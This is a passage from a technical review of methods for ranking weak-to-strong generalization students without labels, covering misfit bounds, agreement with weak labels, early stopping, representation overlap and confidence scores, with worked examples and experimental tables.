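This is how far the tangent to ψ at y lies below the curve at x. Choosing ψ(x) = x² gives (x − y)², the squared error. Another choice gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probabilities, which differs from cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, only by a constant that depends on the task. Pythagoras' inequality holds for all these divergences, so the proof carries over:

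student cross-entropy ≤ teacher cross-entropy − KL(student, teacher)

But KL divergence is not symmetric, and the result requires a student that minimizes it with its own predictions in the first position, whereas ordinary training puts the weak labels first. The convexity requirement is also harder to meet, because averaging the probabilities from two logistic classifiers usually doesn't produce another one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) calls convexity essential to the proof. Mulgund and Pabbaraju get around this by training a weighted mixture of k classifiers, which adds an error term that vanishes as k grows. In their experiments with k = 100, the gain closely followed the misfit.

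The result is also about cross-entropy, not accuracy. A student can have lower cross-entropy than another student but get more answers wrong, for instance if it is less confident in its mistakes.

### Choosing among eight teachers

Charikar and colleagues used their bound to derive a selection rule. They train a student on each available teacher's labels and keep the student with the smallest value of teacher error minus misfit. They tested the rule on molecular data. The strong model was MolBERT, a 12-layer network pretrained on molecules, and the eight teachers were 2-layer networks that differed in width (hidden dimension). The table shows the results for Lipop, a dataset of lipophilicity measurements (how readily a molecule dissolves in fats), averaged over three data splits. The last column is the difference between the two columns before it.

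| Teacher's hidden dimension | Teacher error − misfit | True student error | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.897 | 1.071 | 0.174 |
| 48 | 0.973 | 1.129 | 0.156 |
| 24 | 1.033 | 1.120 | 0.087 |
| 64 | 1.062 | 1.144 | 0.082 |
| 32 | 1.062 | 1.130 | 0.068 |
| 16 | 1.146 | 1.195 | 0.049 |
| 12 | 1.150 | 1.187 | 0.037 |
| 8 | 1.196 | 1.240 | 0.044 |

All eight students have errors that exceed their scores, by 0.04 to 0.17, which could not happen if the exact theorem applied. The scores still put the students in nearly the right order. Only three of the 28 pairs are in the wrong order (48 and 24, 64 and 32, 16 and 12), which gives a rho of 0.93 and a tau of 0.79, and the rule picks the best student.

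The estimation errors don't cancel here, since the underestimate is about four times as large for the best student as for the worst. They happen to help the ranking by spreading the scores over a range of 0.30, compared with 0.17 for the true errors. Suppose, for example, that the teacher is perfect but the student can't represent the truth exactly, and the student's smallest possible error is 0.1. The teacher's error is 0, and the student's misfit and true error are both 0.1, so the score is −0.1, which is 0.2 too low. Better teachers may cause larger underestimates for this reason.

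The differences among the middle rows are too small to order them reliably. The students of teachers 24, 48, 32 and 64 have true errors between 1.120 and 1.144, and neighbors in that order differ by 0.001 to 0.013. The standard deviations of those errors across the three splits are 0.012 to 0.042. The scores of students 64 and 32 differ by only 0.0005, with standard deviations of about 0.05. Since every teacher faced the same splits, the differences may be more stable than these standard deviations suggest, but the table mainly supports a coarser ranking, which the score reproduces: student 96 first, then the middle four, then 12 and 16, then 8.

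Results are weaker on two other molecular datasets, ESOL and FreeSolv. On ESOL, the rule again picks the best student, but rho is 0.64 and tau is 0.50. On FreeSolv, it picks the fourth best of eight, with a rho of 0.57 and a tau of 0.36. The selected student's error is 5.00, compared with 3.84 for the best student and 6.51 for an average one. Five of the sixteen scores are negative, which is impossible for a squared error. Charikar and colleagues take this as a sign that the extra error terms are not negligible. On both datasets, the scores most underestimate the error of teacher 12's student, which is ranked in the middle although it is one of the two worst.

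Larger teachers are usually better, so one could instead rank the students by their teachers' hidden dimension. This simpler rule ignores misfit and does about as well.

| Dataset | Rho, teacher error − misfit | Rho, hidden dimension | True rank of the student each rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 0.93 | 0.76 | 1st and 1st |
| ESOL | 0.64 | 0.93 | 1st and 1st |
| FreeSolv | 0.57 | 0.93 | 4th and 3rd |

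These correlations are noisy because each dataset has only eight students, and ranking by size would not help a developer whose teachers are all the same size. Still, the misfit rule doesn't clearly add anything to what a developer would already have guessed.

The rule isn't fully label-free either, because it uses the teacher's true error. A developer who has true labels to measure that error could usually score the students on the same labels. If all the students share a teacher, the teacher's error doesn't affect their ranking, but with several teachers, differences in teacher error can decide the order. Li and Cai prove that unlabeled data may not be enough to identify the best student, even when they are enough to determine how much each student gains over its own teacher.

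### Yes-or-no tasks

On a yes-or-no question, a student and a teacher that disagree can't both be wrong. This gives an exact formula for the student's accuracy. Let a be the teacher's accuracy, d the share of items on which the two disagree, and c the share of those disagreements in which the student is right. The student gains d × c of the items by correcting the teacher and loses d × (1 − c) by replacing a right answer with a wrong one, so

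student accuracy = a + d × (2c − 1)

Suppose the teacher is 70% accurate. A student that disagrees with it on 15% of items and is right in 80% of those cases reaches 79% accuracy. A second student disagrees more often, on 25% of items, but is less accurate, at 75%, because it is right in only 60% of those cases. If it still disagreed on 25% of items, it would have to be right in more than 68% of them to overtake the first student.

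The developer can measure the disagreement rate d but not c. From d alone, she can infer only that the student's accuracy is within d of the teacher's. For example, a student that agrees with a 70% accurate teacher on 95% of items has an accuracy between 65% and 75%.

Charikar and colleagues explain why this problem doesn't arise in their regression theorem. If the student is the point nearest to the teacher in a convex set that contains the truth, the student is closer to the truth than the teacher whenever the two differ. In classification, the kind of disagreement may matter as well as the amount.

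It helps to separate two reasons why one student may agree with the teacher more than another. Let p be the student's accuracy on the items the teacher gets right, and m the share of the teacher's mistakes that the student copies. Then

student accuracy = a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − m)

agreement with the teacher = a × p + (1 − a) × m

If two students copy the same share m of the teacher's mistakes and differ only in p, the one that agrees more with the teacher is more accurate, but if they differ only in m, the one that agrees more is less accurate. Disagreement is therefore a good score when the developer knows whether her candidates differ only in p or only in m. She can't measure p or m without true labels, although representation-overlap scores are meant to measure something close to m.

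There is one favorable case in which accuracy on weak labels ranks students perfectly. If the teacher's mistakes are random, they have nothing to do with which items a student gets wrong, and the agreement works out to

agreement = (1 − a) + (2a − 1) × student accuracy

For any teacher better than chance, agreement with the weak labels rises with the student's accuracy, but slowly. With a 70% accurate teacher, students with accuracies of 75% and 80% agree with the weak labels on 60% and 62% of items, so a 5-point difference in accuracy produces only a 2-point difference in agreement. A small amount of sampling noise could reverse their ranking.

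### What Burns and colleagues found about agreement

A real teacher's mistakes are not random, and students copy many of them. Burns and colleagues found that under plain training, students agreed with their teachers on a consistently high share of test items, often noticeably higher than the teacher's own accuracy. This is only possible if the student repeats some of the teacher's mistakes. For example, if the teacher is 70% accurate and the student agrees with it on 85% of items, the student must repeat at least half of the teacher's mistakes.

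In several of their comparisons, students that disagreed more with the teacher were also more accurate. On the language tasks, the gains from the confidence loss came with lower agreement, mainly because students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, agreement fell below the student's true accuracy, which by the formulas above happens exactly when the student corrects more than half of its teacher's mistakes. Larger students also copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they have more capacity to fit the weak labels.

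The chess results fit this pattern less well. Larger students again disagreed more with their teachers, but PGR fell with student size, and accuracy appeared flat with the smallest teachers. Chess puzzles have many possible answers, so a student can disagree with a wrong teacher and still be wrong. The larger students' extra disagreement may just reflect more varied mistakes.

These comparisons also mix students of different sizes or training methods, and both can affect disagreement directly. For example, the confidence loss is designed to encourage disagreement, so a developer who uses disagreement to choose between it and plain training will probably favor the confidence loss even on tasks where it doesn't help.

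Burns and colleagues studied copying more directly in a small experiment with linear classifiers. They extracted features of SciQ science questions from a model in the GPT-4 family. The teachers used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could in principle reproduce any teacher exactly. The student improved little on its teachers and agreed with them much more often than they were right. When the researchers instead trained the student on true labels, some of them randomly flipped to match the teachers' accuracy, it became substantially more accurate than its labels. When they randomly flipped some of one teacher's labels, the student recovered roughly that teacher's original accuracy, which suggests that it filtered out the random errors but kept the teacher's own.

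They also made copying trivial by adding the teacher's answer to every question. The average PGR dropped from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. They worry that future models may be much better at imitating their human supervisors than current students are at imitating small models. In that case, agreement with the weak labels would be an even worse guide to accuracy.

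### Ordering checkpoints

The relation between disagreement and accuracy can change direction within a single training run. Here is an invented run on a balanced yes-or-no task with a 70% accurate teacher. The middle columns give the share of all items on which the student corrects a teacher mistake or replaces the teacher's right answer with a wrong one.

| Checkpoint | Corrected | Lost | Accuracy on weak labels | True accuracy |
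|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 15 | 35 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 16 | 13 | 71 | 73 |
| 2 | 15 | 5 | 80 | 80 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 89 | 75 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 95 | 71 |

The student learns mostly the teacher's correct answers up to checkpoint 2, and mostly its mistakes after that. Accuracy on the weak labels rises throughout, so it orders the first three rows correctly and the last three in reverse. Over the whole run, rho is 0.3, and a developer who keeps the checkpoint with the best fit loses 9 points of accuracy. Choosing the checkpoint that disagrees most with the teacher would be worse, because that is the untrained model. The misfit theorem doesn't help either, because most checkpoints have not yet reached the closest fit to the weak labels.

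When a student changes some of its answers to match the teacher's, its accuracy rises if the teacher is right on more than half of those items. The teacher is likely to be right that often early in training, when the student still gets many easy items wrong. Later, the teacher may be wrong on most of the items where they still disagree.

The timing depends heavily on the kind of mistake in the labels. Burns and colleagues plotted agreement during training on three datasets, using their label sets with equal error rates. With mistakes from a real weak model, the student often generalized at first and then learned the mistakes. With mistakes on the longest questions, an easy pattern to learn, it began learning them much sooner. With random mistakes, generalization often improved throughout training. Since all the label sets had the same accuracy, even a developer who knew her teacher's accuracy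 could not have used it to decide when to stop.

Their main experiments suggest that the gap between the models matters too. When teacher and student were close in size, true accuracy typically rose throughout training, so fit to the weak labels should order those checkpoints fairly well. When the gap was large, true accuracy fell late in training, which makes the ordering unreliable. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) also reports significant overfitting to wrong weak labels in three series of language models trained on mathematics problems.

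Checking weak-label accuracy on a separate validation set, as Burns and colleagues did, can detect overfitting when a student memorizes individual wrong labels in its training data, because its agreement with the validation labels should then fall. But if the student learns the teacher's systematic mistakes, agreement rises, because the teacher makes the same mistakes on the validation set. This may be why using weak labels to decide when to stop training did so much worse than using true labels.

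### Theory of early stopping

*From Linear to Nonlinear* analyzes a simple setting in which a student learns the task before it learns the teacher's mistakes. Each example contains easy features, hard features or both. The teacher can learn only the easy features, so it guesses on examples that contain only hard ones. But it correctly labels the examples that contain both, and the student can learn the hard features from those. The paper proves that with enough data, there is an early point in training at which the student fits every correct weak label, disagrees with every wrong one, and has almost no error on new examples.

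The paper doesn't prove that accuracy must later decline, as it does in its simulation. Its proposed explanation is that once the student fits the correct labels, most of the remaining training loss comes from the wrong ones. Those labels then dominate the updates, and the student starts to unlearn the hard features.

At the best stopping point in this setting, the student agrees with the weak labels exactly as often as the teacher is right, about 85% of the time in the simulation. One possible rule is therefore to stop training when this agreement reaches the teacher's accuracy. The rule requires an estimate of that accuracy, and it works only if the student becomes nearly perfect before it learns any mistakes. In the invented run above, it would stop at checkpoint 1, where the student's accuracy is 73%, although another checkpoint reaches 80%. Agreement above the teacher's accuracy is still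 a useful warning sign, because it always means that the student has copied some mistakes.

A close fit to the weak labels doesn't always do harm. *From Linear to Nonlinear* proves that, with less data, students that fit every weak label can end up either nearly perfect or with substantial error on the hard examples, depending on how many examples they were trained on. In the simulation, a student trained on 2,000 examples ended up more accurate than its teacher but one trained on only 75 did not, a difference that could not have been detected from their fit to the training labels.

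The paper also reports results for students trained to the end on modified images of handwritten digits. The gain over the teacher was −1.4 points with 500 examples, +2.4 with 1,000, +2.0 with 1,500, and about +0.7 with 2,000 or 2,500. This rise and fall matches the theory, but the evidence is weak because the students' accuracies had standard deviations of 1.2 to 4 points over five runs. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) prove a similar result for linear regression without early stopping in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The student beats its teacher only if the number of weak labels is in an intermediate range, because it has too little to learn from when there are too few labels and inherits the teacher's noise when there are too many.

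The choice of stopping point can greatly affect how much the student improves on the teacher. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies networks in which only the final layer learns. In the best case, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth would cut the student's to about a hundredth. The improvement can be smaller or disappear, depending on the stopping time and the target function.

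## Ranking by the overlap of teacher and student representations

A developer could interpret agreement between student and teacher more easily if they knew how many of the teacher's mistakes the student copies. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, tries to predict this from the two models' representations, the vectors they turn their inputs into. A student can only learn mistakes that its representations can express. The paper's score therefore measures how much the student can represent that the teacher can't, and a lower score should mean a better student.

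### Which mistakes the student learns

The theory treats fine-tuning as fitting a regularized linear function to fixed representations. Let y be the list of true labels for n examples. A model trained on y predicts a smoothed version of it, in which patterns that the representations express strongly survive and other patterns shrink towards zero. This smoothing amounts to multiplying y by a matrix, P_w for the weak teacher and P_s for the strong student. In outline, then,

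teacher's labels = P_w y

student's predictions = P_s P_w y

ceiling's predictions = P_s y

The student's predictions differ from the ceiling's by P_s(I − P_w)y, where I is the identity matrix, (I − P_w)y is the teacher's error, and P_s keeps the part of that error that the student can learn. The paper proves that the mean square of this difference matches the gap between student and ceiling on new examples, up to a term that vanishes as the data grow.

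The proof assumes that each model's representations have a principal part, which is nearly the same in the sample as in the whole population, and a remainder that is small or resembles noise. Only what a model learns through the principal part carries over to new examples, so P_w and P_s use only that part.

In one of the paper's examples, the label is a random number with variance 1. The student's principal feature is the label itself, while the teacher's is a mixture whose variance is 60% label and 40% noise. The teacher's squared error is 0.4, of which 0.16 comes from predictions that are too close to zero and 0.24 from the noise. The student copies the first error, but its principal feature can't represent the noise, so its error on new examples is only 0.16. It still fits the weak labels almost perfectly on the training examples, because it can memorize the noise using thousands of irrelevant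 features.

The theorem is about the student's gap to the ceiling rather than its accuracy. If the ceiling is nearly perfect, the gap is close to the student's error. With light regularization and well-behaved representations, the student's error is roughly the gap plus the ceiling's error. Students that share a base model and training settings also share a ceiling, so the ceiling's error is a shared bias that doesn't change their order.

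### Computing the score without labels

The developer doesn't know y, so the paper replaces it with the worst case. The operator norm of a matrix, written ‖·‖, is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any list of numbers. This gives

gap to the ceiling ≤ C × ‖P_s(I − P_w)‖² + a vanishing term

where C is the average squared label, which is the same for every teacher. The score is the norm ‖P_s(I − P_w)‖, which lies between 0 and 1. Computing it takes four steps.

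1. Run the unlabeled examples through both models and record their representations. These are the last-layer embeddings if only a final layer will be trained. For models that will be fine-tuned throughout, the paper uses activation maps as a rough substitute.
2. Keep the principal part. With embeddings, this means keeping the principal components whose variance is at least a fraction α of the largest one's. With activation maps, which are much bigger, the paper applies the same kind of cut-off to individual coordinates.
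3. For each model, take the inner product of every pair of examples' representations and divide by n. This gives an n × n matrix K, from which P = K(K + βI)⁻¹. The number β stands for the effective regularization, which includes explicit penalties and the effects of things like early stopping. With β = 0.1, P keeps 91% of a pattern whose eigenvalue in K is 1, but only 9% of one whose eigenvalue is 0.01.
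4. Multiply P_s by I − P_w and take the operator norm.

In the example above, the score is √0.4, or 0.63, so the bound on the gap is 0.4, while the true gap is 0.16. If the label's share of the teacher's feature rises to 80%, the score falls to 0.45, the bound to 0.2 and the true gap to 0.04. The bound is far too high in both cases, but the score ranks the two teachers correctly. The paper also derives a second version of the score, ‖P_s(I − P_w)P_s‖, whose bound is exact in this example. The two versions performed about equally well in the experiments.

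Scoring by the worst case can also reverse the order. Suppose that the student represents two independent features, A and B, and the label is A. One teacher represents A perfectly but does not represent B at all. Its student makes no errors, but the teacher's score is 1, the worst possible value, because it would be useless for predicting B. A second teacher represents both features with 40% noise. Its student has an error of 0.16, but the teacher's score is better, at 0.63, so a developer would choose it. The score depends on the inputs and the two models but not on the task, so it should work best when teachers that are better in general are also better at the specific task.

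### Three experiments with different teachers

Xue and colleagues tested the score in three settings. In each, they kept the student's base model fixed, trained a separate student on each teacher's labels, and compared the students' true errors with the scores.

| Student | Teachers | Tasks | Part of the student trained | Settings of α and β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT | 150 small transformers | ESOL, FreeSolv, Lipop | Final layer | 0.1 throughout |
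| NV-Embed-v2 | 22 embedding models | Justice, Commonsense | Final layer | Same for both tasks |
| Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | SciQ, Amazon Polarity, Cosmos QA | Whole model | Best of 98 for each task |

The first setting uses the molecular datasets that Charikar and colleagues used to test misfit. Its 150 teachers all have two layers, with three different widths and between 1 and 50 epochs of pretraining. In the second setting, the models turn a text into a single vector, and the tasks are yes-or-no questions about moral concepts. The third setting follows the procedure of Burns and colleagues, with teachers of roughly 60 to 770 million parameters. This setting is the furthest from the theory because fine-tuning changes the representations and the tasks are classification rather than regression.

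*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports strong Spearman correlations between the score and student error in all three settings. The correlation in the third setting is particularly impressive because the derivation doesn't strictly apply there.

However, the 22 embedding models range from one that just averages word vectors to much stronger models, so the score may still order the best few poorly. More pretraining usually produces better representations, so a developer might rank the 150 molecular teachers well just by counting their pretraining epochs. Pooling the three widths may also raise the correlation, for the same reason that pooling model sizes does.

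### Is it just model size?

The paper checks the score against teacher size. Some of the narrowest molecular teachers (width 64) produced better students than some of width 128, probably because they were pretrained longer. The score reflected this difference. Width was a good guide for Charikar and colleagues' eight teachers but is less useful when teachers also differ in pretraining.

For the language models, the researchers compared the score with the dimension of each teacher's activation map and the dimension of its principal part. They included only teachers whose activation maps had at most 8,000 dimensions on Cosmos QA and Amazon Polarity, and at most 10,000 on SciQ. Within these groups, the score still correlated strongly with student error, while both dimensions correlated poorly with it.

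This is decent evidence that the score measures more than size. But removing the largest teachers narrows the range of sizes, which almost guarantees a weaker correlation with size, and the paper doesn't explain why the limit is different for SciQ. The comparison also favors the score, because its settings were tuned to each dataset and the activation-map dimension has nothing to tune. The teacher's own accuracy would be a harder baseline to beat. Developers often train the weak teacher on true labels, and if they have kept a few of those for testing, they can measure its accuracy directly.

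### How label-free is the tuning?

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* presents its theory, in the lay summary, as a way to estimate weak-to-strong performance without labeled data. The formula contains no labels, but someone has to choose four numbers, an α and a β for the teachers and another pair for the student.

These choices can matter a lot. Without regularization, P_s and P_w would be plain projections, which keep some patterns whole and delete the rest. If the student's principal part had more dimensions than the teacher's, the student could always express some pattern that the teacher could not express at all. The score would be 1 for every such teacher, so it could not rank them. β lets the score take intermediate values, and α determines how many dimensions count.

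As mentioned earlier, the Qwen-7B experiment used true labels to choose among 98 combinations. These come from two values of α, shared by both sides, and seven values of β for each side. A developer without labels could not identify the best combination.

In an appendix to the paper, even the worst of the 98 combinations had a correlation of around 0.6 on all three datasets, which limits how much the tuning can have helped. With 28 teachers, a score unrelated to student error would have a rho with a standard deviation of about 0.19, so 0.6 is very unlikely to be luck. If scores and errors were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.6 would put about 71% of pairs in the right order. A developer with a similar task who picked any combination from this grid could expect a correlation between 0.6 and the published result.

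This is reassuring only for settings within the grid. The seven values of β range from 0.2 to 8, whereas the molecular experiment used 0.1 and the embedding experiment used 0.0001 for the teachers and 0.01 for the student. A developer with a new kind of model would not know which of these values to start from. In the embedding experiment, some settings gave noticeably lower correlations.

The paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose the settings for the first two experiments. The molecular one looks the least tuned, because all four values are 0.1 on all three datasets. The embedding experiment is harder to judge. It used the same settings for both tasks, but α was 50 times larger for the student than for the teachers and β 100 times larger, and someone would probably not pick those ratios by default. A cleaner test would tune the settings on some datasets and report the correlation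 on others.

### A score for teachers only

All of these experiments vary the teacher and keep the student's base model fixed. The score is little help with the other choices a developer must make. Two students with the same base model and teacher get the same score even if only one was trained with the confidence loss, or if they differ only in random seed. Two teachers fine-tuned from the same base model also get the same score, even if one was trained on ten times as many true labels.

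Changing β to reflect how each student was trained doesn't solve this. Increasing the student's β shrinks P_s, so the score can only stay the same or fall, and the most heavily regularized student always gets the best score. In the extreme case, the student predicts zero for every example and gets a perfect score of 0, because the ceiling it is compared with has the same regularization and would predict zero too. If a developer treated early stopping as extra regularization, the earliest checkpoint would score best for the same reason.

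The score is just as unsuitable for choosing the student's base model. A model that represents very little can't learn many of its teacher's mistakes, so it scores well, but it can't learn much of the task either. To correct for this, the developer would need each ceiling's error, and measuring that requires true labels.

Regularization affects which student is best. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves that, in linear regression, a student can compensate for a teacher trained with too little regularization. The overlap score doesn't capture this effect, because lowering the teacher's β never makes the score worse.

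Even among teachers, the score leaves out the random errors that a teacher trained on few labels makes, which depend on which examples it happened to see. The theory assumes that the teacher had enough true labels to learn whatever its principal representations allow, so its remaining mistakes come from what it can't represent. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) finds that the student inherits the random errors in full within the features that both models share, but averages out much of them within features that only the teacher has.

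Without regularization, a teacher with the same representations as the student would score 0, because the student can't represent anything that the teacher misses. But according to Dong and colleagues' analysis, the student would inherit all of that teacher's random error. A low overlap score is therefore more trustworthy when the teachers had plenty of true labels, or at least similar numbers of them.

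No one seems to have independently tested the score's rankings since 2025, and the closest later work is mostly theoretical. Li and Cai cite the score as predicting trends "under particular representation models", and their own theory of several teachers uses the same idea of inherited error. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) includes image experiments that vary the student instead of the teacher. It trains classifiers on five pretrained vision models, using labels from AlexNet, an older and weaker image network, and tracks the PGR during training. It describes each student by the smallest number of principal components that preserves 90% of its performance. This measure differs from the overlap score and requires knowing how well the student performs.

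## Ranking by confidence and the distribution of predictions

Representation overlap gives the same score to every student with the same base model and teacher. Confidence scores can distinguish these students because they depend on each student's own predictions. They also take little extra computation, since a classifier already outputs a probability for each answer. But many of the choices a developer wants to compare affect confidence directly, whether or not they affect accuracy.

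### The scores and the labels they need

A student assigns probabilities to k possible answers for each of n unlabeled items, giving a prediction matrix with one row per item and one column per answer. The entropy of a list of probabilities is H(p) = −Σ p log p, which is 0 when one answer has all the probability and largest when all answers are equally likely. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* compares twelve scores computed from model outputs, including these six.

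| Score | Formula | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | mean over items of the largest probability in the row | None |
| Negative entropy | −(mean over items of H(row)) | None |
| Average thresholded confidence (ATC) | share of items whose confidence exceeds a threshold t | True labels on another dataset, to set t |
| Class entropy | H(average row) | None, but assumes balanced classes |
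| Information maximization (IM) | class entropy − mean over items of H(row) | None, but assumes balanced classes |
| Nuclear norm | sum of the matrix's singular values / √(min(n, k) × n) | None |

The first three scores measure how confident the student is in each answer. Class entropy measures dispersity, the study's term for how evenly the student's predictions are spread over the possible answers. IM and the nuclear norm combine confidence and dispersity.

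To use ATC, the developer takes a labeled dataset and sets t so that the share of items with confidence above t equals the student's accuracy on that dataset. If the student gets 900 of 1,000 labeled items right, the developer sets t so that any 900 of the 1,000 have confidence above it, whether or not the student got those items right. If 780 of 1,000 new items then have confidence above t, the estimated accuracy is 78%.

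ATC is only useful if the labeled items differ from the new ones, for instance because people can label only the easier questions. If both sets contain the same kind of items, ATC returns roughly the accuracy the developer has already measured. Setting the threshold with weak labels doesn't help, because ATC would then return roughly the student's agreement with its teacher.

In *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation*, Maaz, Qiao and colleagues (2023) prove that ATC depends only on the order in which a confidence measure ranks the items. With two possible answers, the largest probability, negative entropy and several other measures rank items identically, so they give the same estimate. Their rankings can differ when there are three or more answers. For example, the predictions (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) have the same largest probability but different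 entropies.

Even on yes-or-no tasks, average confidence and average entropy can rank students differently. A student that is 80% confident on every item has higher average confidence than one that is 99% confident on half the items and 60% on the rest (80% against 79.5%). But the second student has the lower average entropy, 0.36 against 0.50 (in natural logarithms), so negative entropy ranks it first.

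### When overconfidence cancels out

A student's overconfidence is its average confidence minus its accuracy. If this bias is the same for every student, average confidence still ranks them correctly.

But confidence can change without a change in accuracy. A classifier computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits. Doubling all the logits in a yes-or-no task changes none of the answers but raises a confidence of 80% to 94%. This would not affect ATC, because the items stay in the same order, but ranking by average confidence would put the modified student above the original.

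Weak-to-strong training can have similar effects, partly because of the form of the weak labels. In their language experiments, Burns and colleagues trained students on soft labels, which are the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, the student's loss is lowest when it also predicts 0.7, but if the developer first rounds the label to "yes", the loss is lowest when it predicts 1. Two students, one trained on each kind of label, could therefore give much the same answers with very different confidence.

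A student that closely fits soft labels also takes on its teacher's confidence. Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated, meaning that the teacher's confidence matched how often it was right. The average confidence of such a student would then mostly reflect the teacher's accuracy, so it might help rank students of different teachers, but not students of the same one.

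Confidence also tends to rise with training length when labels are rounded, because a student that already gives the same answers as its teacher can reduce its loss further by increasing its logits. This rise tends to continue even after the student's true accuracy has begun to fall, so a developer who ranks checkpoints by confidence will tend to stop training too late.

### A loss that rewards confidence

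The auxiliary confidence loss of Burns and colleagues, which raised PGR so much for their largest students, trains the student partly on its own answers:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, its own hardened answer)

CE is the cross-entropy between the student's prediction and a target. The hardened answer is 1 if the student's probability of "yes" is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold changes from batch to batch so that exactly half the items count as "yes". The weight α rises linearly from 0 to its maximum over the first 20% of training.

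This is equivalent to training on a single target, (1 − α) × weak label + α × hardened answer. Suppose the teacher is 82% confident in "yes" and α is 0.75, the maximum for the largest students. If the student answers "no", its target for "no" is 0.25 × 0.18 + 0.75, or 79.5%, so the loss helps it disagree with its teacher, as intended. If the student also answers "yes", its target for "yes" rises from 82% to 0.25 × 0.82 + 0.75, or 95.5%, without changing the answer.

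In a constructed example, two students share a teacher that is 82% confident on every item. Student P is trained plainly on the teacher's soft labels and reaches 76% accuracy with an average confidence of 82%. Student Q is trained with the confidence loss and reaches 74% accuracy. If Q agrees with the teacher on 85% of items and meets its target confidence of 95.5% on those items and 79.5% on the rest, its average confidence is 0.85 × 95.5 + 0.15 × 79.5, or about 93%.

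| Student | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, plain training | 76% | 82% | 6 points |
| Q, confidence loss | 74% | 93% | 19 points |

P is 2 points more accurate than Q, but Q's overconfidence is 13 points greater, so Q appears 11 points better. A developer who ranks by average confidence would pick Q and lose 2 points of accuracy. Collecting more unlabeled items would not help, because the bias is specific to each configuration.

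Average confidence would probably favor the confidence loss whether or not it improves accuracy, so it can't show a developer when to use it.

Sometimes the choice of loss has little effect on accuracy. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* compares five losses on CAI-Harmless, a dataset about harmless replies, using three teacher–student pairs from the GPT-2 family. The best and worst losses were only 0.2 to 0.9 points apart. The confidence loss changed accuracy by −0.24, +0.63 and −0.07 points relative to plain training. According to the paper, this loss increases student confidence and needs careful tuning of the warm-up phase, so even two students trained with it may differ in overconfidence.

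Few studies seem to have measured how much overconfidence varies between weak-to-strong students. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) notes that the role of calibration in this setting is understudied.

Confidence may still be useful for finding the items that a single student gets right. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies data in which a misleading cue agrees with the label for a majority of examples but not for a minority. In one of its settings, the items on which the student was most confident came almost entirely from the majority group, and both teacher and student nearly always labeled them correctly. A developer could therefore use confidence to select training examples, though few would come from the minority group. But the more confident of two students isn't necessarily the more accurate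 one.

### Adding the spread of predictions

One might hope that a score that also considers the spread of predictions would rank P above Q. On a balanced yes-or-no task, it usually can't. If a student's average probability of "yes" is one half, the singular values of its prediction matrix are √(n/2) and √(n/2) × 2 × SD, where SD is the standard deviation of its "yes" probabilities. The formula for the nuclear norm then simplifies to

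nuclear norm = 1/2 + SD

A student that is unsure about everything always predicts 0.5, so its SD is 0 and its score is 0.5. A student that is certain of every answer has an SD of 0.5 and a score of 1. If the student's confidence is the same on every item, the nuclear norm equals that confidence.

If P and Q both have balanced predictions, P's nuclear norm is at most 0.90 and Q's is at least 0.93, no matter how their confidence varies between items, so the nuclear norm also reverses this pair. IM doesn't help much either, because both students have the same class entropy, so the order depends only on their average entropy. On such tasks, the spread of predictions adds useful information mainly when some students favor one answer more than other students do.

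### Evidence from image classifiers

*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* tested how well these scores rank image classifiers. It used 180 models trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 categories, and 90 vision-language models that were not. It ranked these models on variants of ImageNet such as sketches, blurred images and unusual views of objects. It also ranked 65 models trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small images in ten categories, and models for three tasks with natural shifts between training and test data. These tasks were detecting tumors in tissue slides (Camelyon17, 45 models), classifying images in different styles (DomainNet), and identifying which of 182 kinds of animal a camera trap has photographed (iWildCam, 66 models).

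The table gives Spearman's rho between each score and true performance. The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 columns are averages over several test sets. The overall average gives equal weight to ImageNet, to CIFAR-10 and to the other three tasks as a group.

| Score | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Camelyon17 | DomainNet | iWildCam | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
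| Negative entropy | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| ATC | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Class entropy | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.63 | −0.42 | 0.53 |
| IM | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.83 | −0.19 | 0.68 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The nuclear norm had the highest overall average of all twelve scores. ATC did slightly better on ImageNet but much worse on the three tasks with natural shifts. The researchers attribute the worse results to thresholds that no longer fit when the test data differ too much from the labeled data.

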